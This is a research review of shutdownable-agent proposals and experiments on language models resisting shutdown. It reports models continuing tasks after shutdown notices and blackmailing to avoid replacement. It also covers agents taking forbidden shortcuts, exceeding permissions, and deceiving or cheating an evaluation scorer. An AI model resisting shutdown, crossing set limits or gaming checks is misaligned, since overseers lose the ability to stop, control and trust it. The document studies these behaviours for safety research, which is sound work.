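Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent might prefer four coins to two in trajectories of equal length, but it has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however many coins each contains. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

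Thornley's agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, which is different from being indifferent between them. An agent that is indifferent between a short run with two coins and a long run with four should prefer a short run with three coins to the long run with four, because it prefers three coins to two in a short run. It would then have a preference between runs of different lengths. Thornley's agent still chooses at random between the short run with three coins and the long run with four. Its preferences are incomplete, whereas the power-seeking theorems and Thornley's own shutdown theorems assume complete preferences, as Cullen and colleagues point out.

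Thornley argues that such an agent need not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because a competent agent never entirely rules out running for any particular length of time. Whether or not it resists, it thinks it might run for a short or a long time, so its decision depends on how it chooses between two gambles over the same set of lengths.

Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free flavour chosen by a spinning wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours. You wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to make one of them more likely. Similarly, an agent that has no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

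In Thornley's main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| Action | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

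An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because doing so yields one more paperclip than resisting, whether the run is short or long.

The argument requires that resistance set back the agent's goals, however long the agent ends up running. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals. Even a weak and inconsistent aversion to tampering would help, because it makes resisting less attractive to the agent.

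Thornley discusses some exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its off switch because that is the best site, although it would leave the switch alone if the best site were elsewhere. An agent might also treat surviving after it resists as evidence that it is powerful and can make many more paperclips. Among outcomes where the agent runs for a long time, resisting would then look better than allowing shutdown, and Neutrality would no longer settle the choice. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, since surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of its power.

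As defined, the proposal covers only restrictions that affect how long the agent runs. If people will shut the robot down after 100 steps whether or not it removes the lock, neutrality gives it no reason to leave the lock in place, because it can still prefer 100 steps that end in C to 100 steps that end in A.

### The DReST experiments

Cullen and colleagues train agents in this way with a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent faces the same problem 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier choices. Its reward for collecting a coin is

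λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen, i is the number of the current attempt, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible run lengths, and the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts. On the third attempt, its reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again and by about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

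Cullen and colleagues used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train agents on small grids with coins, walls and a button that delays shutdown. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on coin problems written as text. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects, out of those available in a run of the length it chose. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses evenly between two lengths. The table gives the results on problems the agents had not seen in training.

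| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent, PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| Grid agent, A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Language model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

A neutrality of 0.747 corresponds to choosing one length about 79 percent of the time and the other 21 percent. In one test of 1,000 written problems, the DReST language model pressed the button 436 times and left it alone 564 times. It always took the best coin available for the length it chose. The grid agents trained with DReST were also more useful on new grids, and Cullen and colleagues think this is because random choices reduced overfitting. On the training grids, the PPO agent with the ordinary reward was more useful, scoring 0.947 compared with 0.886 for the DReST agent.

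These results also count against the assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. If an agent's goal were drawn separately at random for each new grid, the agent would nearly always have a favourite run and choose it every time, so its neutrality would be close to 0. Instead, most of what it learned carried over, and more carried over when the training was more varied. After 20 million steps, a PPO agent trained on 34 grids had a neutrality of 0.524 on new ones. Adding rotated, reflected and shifted versions, for a total of 976 grids, raised this to 0.805. The new grids were still much more like the training grids than a real building would be.

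The oversight test gives weaker support to the proposal. The DReST language model chose to influence the overseer 47 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the model trained with the ordinary reward. But a neutral agent should never do so in the example problem, because leaving the overseer alone brings more coins whether shutdown comes early (21 instead of 8) or late (46 instead of 30). We would expect a similar rate from a model that had learned to pick at random between two plausible answers. Cullen and colleagues plan to test separately whether their agents make the choices Thornley's argument predicts when the time of shutdown is uncertain.

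They also acknowledge that training an agent to have no preference about run length in any situation might be as hard as aligning it with human preferences. Thornley hypothesizes that it is easier, because the condition is simple and developers can easily observe how long a run lasts.

### The cost to performance

Thorstad objects that this training makes agents worse at their work. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to the length of the run, so an agent can get a perfect score while passing up a longer run in which it would have achieved more. In one of their problems, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. An agent trained on the ordinary reward always gets 4, while one that chooses each length half the time gets 3 on average.

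Thorstad notes that the number of coins lost can be as large as we like if the longer run offers enough of them. But with two lengths, an agent that divides its choices evenly between them always gets at least half of what it could have had. If the second coin were worth 100, the agent would get 51 on average.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay their taxes because they reason that they will be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a stranger asks for $10 to protect your parked car. You should pay, because you would rather lose $10 than come back to a smashed windscreen. But the neutral agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so Thornley concludes that it isn't making the same mistake.

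Thornley's answer works if the agent has these preferences. But Thorstad also doubts that we should want agents to have them, since a useful agent can often do more good by running for longer.

Thornley replies that a neutral agent can still make long-term investments. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step unless someone shuts it down first, which has a 1 percent chance of happening. Neutrality alone doesn't settle this choice, so Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up an option's value across the possible run lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. If a dollar counts equally in the short run and the long run, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

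But it would also invest if the chance of an early shutdown were 99 percent, even though investing would then bring 3 cents on average instead of a dollar. Developers can train the agent to give short runs more weight, but those weights don't adjust to the actual chance of shutdown. A neutral agent also won't give up anything to stay on, even when its users would want it to. For example, it wouldn't give up anything to fix a faulty timer that is about to switch it off in the middle of a delivery. As Thorstad says, whether these losses are worth accepting depends on how much agents would resist shutdown without this training.

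## What tests of current models show

Several groups have measured how often language models resist shutdown or cross other limits. These rates alone don't show whether the power-seeking theorems describe the cause, because an agent might remove a restriction for at least three reasons: it wants the extra options, it wants to finish its current task, or it has misunderstood what the user wants. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the test.

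| Change to the test | The agent wants options | The agent wants to finish its task | The agent is confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restriction no longer blocks the task | removal continues | removal stops | removal stops if the instructions no longer conflict |
| Removal opens more options that the task doesn't need | removal becomes more common | no change | no change |
| The instructions state clearly what comes first | removal continues unless the agent cares more about obeying | removal continues unless the agent cares more about obeying | removal stops |

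Clearer wording is therefore a weak test by itself. If the resistance stops, the agent may have been confused, or it may have understood all along and cared more about obeying than about its task. Removing the conflict with the task is a more informative test.

The theorems don't predict that every agent will remove a restriction that isn't in its way. To expect removal in that case, we have to assume the agent has goals beyond its task or has learned a general habit of keeping options open.

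### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to fetch and solve one at a time. As Thorstad describes the experiment, the model received a notice partway through that fetching the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

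According to Thorstad, instructions changed these rates greatly. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A further instruction to comply even if this interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67 percent. Its rate fell to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

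Confusion could explain the results for GPT-5 and o3, but it is a poor explanation for Grok 4's 67 percent, because that instruction addressed the conflict that might have confused the model. Grok 4 seems to have given the task a lot of weight. But the shutdown interrupted the task in all of these versions, so we can't tell from the rates whether any model wanted options for their own sake. Schlatter and colleagues don't claim that the models had a drive to survive. In an online discussion, one of them attributed the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks.

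Thorstad finds the basic result unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also cautions that this is a single study of a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from one model.

### Shutdown after the task

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) reports a similar test that researchers at Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as complying only if its next action was to fetch the problem that would shut it down. Saving its work first counted as a failure. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

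| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| Same instruction, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

They also ran the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each, and neither model resisted. If the runs are independent, 500 runs without resistance suggest a true rate below about 0.6 percent, and 1,000 suggest a rate below about 0.3 percent.

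The last row is the most useful for telling the explanations apart. The models had already submitted their answers, so shutdown could no longer hurt their performance on the task, and they complied even without a clarified instruction. A model that valued staying on for other purposes would still have had a reason to resist. If these models had such a reason, it was too weak to outweigh a simple request.

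The threat to wipe the model is less informative than it seems, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda combined it with an instruction that had already produced full compliance. The threat raises what the model stands to lose, which should matter to an agent that wants to preserve its options, but the test could detect that motive only if it was strong enough to override the instruction.

The models' written reasoning gives some support to the confusion explanation. In 33 percent of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown notice might be part of the real puzzle. Gemini failed fewer times when instructed to allow shutdown, and its reasoning mentioned this possibility in 89 percent of those failures. However, in all of those failures, its reasoning also mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. Gemini may have been both unsure what the user wanted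 and inclined to favour the task when unsure.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Schlatter and colleagues' clarified instructions had not eliminated resistance, and in the DeepMind version of the test they were less effective than the new wording. The re-test did not include Grok 4, the model that had resisted most persistently.

### Does a drive to finish tasks count as power-seeking?

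A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the results were compatible with the worry behind the theorems, because the models might recognise that staying on is useful but not care about this enough to disobey an explicit instruction. One of the post's two authors replied that the results could be explained by ordinary instruction-following and a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because shutdown would stop the task it has been given. The author did not rule out a general form, in which training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task.

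The commenter answered that the general form wasn't needed. If staying on helps with almost every task, a model could work this out afresh each time and resist shutdown each time. This is the majority claim applied to tasks instead of reward functions, and it doesn't require the model to have a goal that lasts from one conversation to the next.

They disagreed mainly about how well developers can control such a model. According to the reply, if a model takes its goals from its instructions, developers can add a constraint that outranks the task. The commenter expected each instruction of this kind to block only the behaviour it named, and thought that longer training on long tasks would strengthen the underlying reasoning. Rajamanoharan and Nanda agree that clarifying instructions is not a general solution. Their experiments covered one behaviour in one environment, so they don't show what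 range of behaviour a broader constraint would prevent.

A result from Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments fits the task explanation less well. Models learned from fictional company emails that another system was about to replace them. Most still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the replacement shared their goals. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and distrust of the scenario.

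Replacing these models would not have blocked any task they had been assigned, so their behaviour is some evidence of a motive beyond finishing a task. That motive was not necessarily a desire for options. Some models reasoned that replacing them must be bad for the company because they had served it well, and others stated that self-preservation was critical. The scenario was also highly artificial.

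### Requests to stop in the middle of work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested shutdown during more ordinary work. They took recordings of agents at work, inserted a stop request at some point in each, and presented the result to a model as its own history. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature showing that the request came from a trusted operator.

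Researchers tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 planned evaluations. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. A response was non-compliant if the model postponed, refused, or tried to carry on working. The overall non-compliance rates were 0.8 percent on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

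Qwen 3.8 27B was non-compliant in 11.7 percent of cases on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 percent in any setting. These rates are far below the 88 to 95 percent in the maths test, but they don't show that newer models resist less, because the instructions, tasks and definition of resistance also differed.

The test also covers disobedience but not the removal of restrictions, because these models had no off switch to tamper with. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would count as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to shut down.

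#### What verification changes

In earlier runs on the two benchmarks, the models received the same requests with no trusted operator and no way to check a signature. Non-compliance averaged 6.6 percent on SWE-bench and 17.3 percent on Terminal-Bench across the seven models. Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 23 percent without the signature check to zero with it.

Part of this difference comes from the scoring. A reply that neither stopped nor continued the task counted as non-compliance only in the runs without verification. If we count every reply that failed to stop, verification reduced the rate from 6.6 to 3.2 percent on SWE-bench and from 17.3 to 9.7 percent on Terminal-Bench. But by the same count, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to stop in 28.5 percent of Terminal-Bench cases with verification and 6.7 percent without it. The verification procedure required replies in a particular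 format, which may have caused some of those failures.

Doubt about who sent a request can be reasonable. Biyani and colleagues also planted false shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. The right response was to carry on, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 false requests. Qwen stopped for none, so some of its resistance to genuine requests may reflect a general wariness of unexpected orders.

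Doubt doesn't explain every case, because some models carried on or asked for a delay after the check had confirmed the request. These cases made up 11 percent of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, 25 percent on SWE-bench and 61 percent on SWE-chat.

#### The reasons that models gave

Biyani and colleagues used a separate AI model to sort non-compliant responses by their stated reason. The table shows the most common categories as percentages of the classified responses.

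| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop, but selects "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

None of the categories describes a wish to keep running for a purpose beyond the task, although a small residual group could include such cases. The two reasons about unfinished work account for about a quarter to a third of responses in each setting. In the fourth row, the models seem to have accepted the order but chosen the wrong command out of confusion.

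Biyani and colleagues warn that these labels do not establish the agents' motives. A model's explanation may not match what produced its behaviour, and on SWE-bench half the responses contained no explanation.

Comparing the six kinds of request gives some evidence that doesn't depend on explanations. One was a notice that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the work. This made finishing pointless, but shutdown still closed off just as many other options. If models resist in order to finish their tasks, they should resist this request least, and they did in all three settings. The resistance rates were 0.5, 1.1 and 0.3 percent, compared with 1.0, 6.4 and 1.2 percent for a notice of a scheduled shutdown, which gave no reason to think the work was no longer wanted.

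The comparison is confounded because the requests also differed in tone and apparent source. In the runs without verification, models resisted an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer even less than they resisted the cancellation, although the overseer had not cancelled the task. The apparent authority of the request therefore also matters.

#### Capability and compliance

More capable models did not consistently resist more in these tests, though they might be expected to because they are better at seeing what helps their goals. The three most capable models resisted most in the maths test, but Biyani and colleagues found no such pattern when they gave nineteen models a plain order to stop, without verification, on SWE-bench tasks. A small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, failed to comply 78 percent of the time, while Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 always complied. Fifteen of the nineteen models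 failed to comply at most 10 percent of the time. Each rate comes from only 50 responses to one prompt, and the same models can behave differently on other tasks. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 failed to comply with the same order in 28 percent of cases.

The results could also be affected if the tested models recognised that they were being tested. Two other AI models rated how much the transcripts looked like evaluations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher, while those based on SWE-chat averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for a reference set of transcripts from real use. Non-compliance was low in both the benchmark and SWE-chat settings. But the ratings don't measure whether the tested models themselves recognised a test.

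### Changing what the agent gains

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most direct test of what drives agents to remove restrictions. It uses seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The restrictions include a rule against spending another team's budget, a limit on which account may run a job, a maintenance pause, and the planned decommissioning of the machine the agent works on. Most of the tasks therefore don't involve shutting down the agent itself.

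Ten models attempted each task three times under eight conditions and took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. The table shows six of the conditions, with counts calculated from the reported differences between conditions.

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful for the task | works | 4 |
| Forbidden, useful, and success is critical | works | 4 |
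| Vague policy, useful | works | 14 |
| Forbidden, useful | blocked | 37 |
| Permitted, useful | works | 17 |
| Permitted, not useful | works | 1 |

Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from about 2 to 18 percent, the largest change in the experiment. We would expect this if agents cross limits mainly when the limits keep them from completing their task. Even with the procedure blocked, the agents stayed within the rules in most runs. In the budget task, for example, GPT-5.5 reported that it could not finish without the finance department's approval.

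The last two rows come closest to testing whether agents want options as such. In both, the policy allowed the shortcut, so an obedient agent had no reason to avoid it. When the shortcut didn't help with the task, the number of agents that took it fell from 17 to 1. An agent that wanted to collect budget, access or running time for later use might have taken it anyway. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied how useful the shortcut was for the task and didn't measure how many options it opened. If the useless shortcuts also opened few options, we would expect the same result from an agent that wanted options.

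Telling agents that success was critical made no difference, but the official procedure still worked in that condition, so the agents could succeed without breaking a rule. The experiment didn't combine high stakes with a blocked procedure, so the stakes may still matter in that case.

Vague policies led to more shortcuts than clear ones, so confusion probably plays some part. But an AI-assisted review of the transcripts found that confusion can't be the whole explanation. In 83 of the 86 cases, the agent was judged to have taken the shortcut in order to complete the task. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document stating the limit, though it may not have understood what it opened.

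A small follow-up tested the two Gemini models, which accounted for two-thirds of all the shortcuts, on the three tasks with the highest rates. With the official procedure blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did stating the limit more specifically. Giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck, which counted as completing the task, also reduced the number to 4. The first two results show that wording affects how often the agents take the shortcut. The third suggests that some agents cross a limit because they have no other way to finish the task.

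Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, while each Gemini model took one in about 17 percent of runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that models take shortcuts partly because the shortcuts help with the task, but they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. The models' goals all came from the prompt, as in *ShutdownMod*. A goal that a model acquires in training could have different effects. In the coin experiments, for example, the fine-tuned model learned to delay its shutdown every time.

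### Permissions and scope limits

Other tests measure how often agents exceed their permissions, but are less useful for finding out why. *DelegationBench* (2026) summarises results from AuthorizationBench, in which four models acted outside their authorisation in 10.5 to 26.6 percent of runs, depending on the set-up. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than when someone had planted malicious instructions, and less often when they asked the user first. The lower rate among agents that asked suggests that some violations came from uncertainty about what the user allowed, although these agents may also be more careful in other ways.

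*ScopeBench* (2026) consists of 30 security tasks, each with a written limit on what the agent may touch. The agent can't reach the requested result in any of them without crossing the limit. This makes the benchmark a good test of whether agents respect limits under pressure, but it can't show whether an agent crosses a limit to finish the task or to gain more options. Telling these apart would require matching tasks that the agent can finish without crossing the limit.

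*Permission Denied* (2026) compares tasks that a set of enforced limits affects with tasks that it doesn't. Agents ran into at least one limit in 14.4 percent of attempts when the limits didn't affect the task, 51.6 percent when they did, and 67.8 percent when the limits made the task impossible. Agents therefore mostly run into limits that are in their way. But the figures count actions that the system blocked, many of which may have been innocent. *Permission Denied* also presents the figures as associations, not causes.

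To test the theorems' central idea, an experiment would have to vary how many options an agent gains by removing a restriction while keeping removal equally useful for the task. None of these experiments does so. Researchers could give agents two restrictions that are equally irrelevant to a task, one closing off a few futures and the other many more, and see whether agents remove the second more often. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a possible measure, an estimate of how many alternative futures an agent can reach or influence, but making such estimates in complex environments remains difficult.

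Evidence from outside benchmarks also points to task completion as the motive. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that agents routinely overstepped their bounds or used deception to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

After the attack on Hugging Face a month later, METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to make the scorer of a security evaluation accept cheating (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's August report found that the apparent motive for the attack was to learn how that scorer worked.
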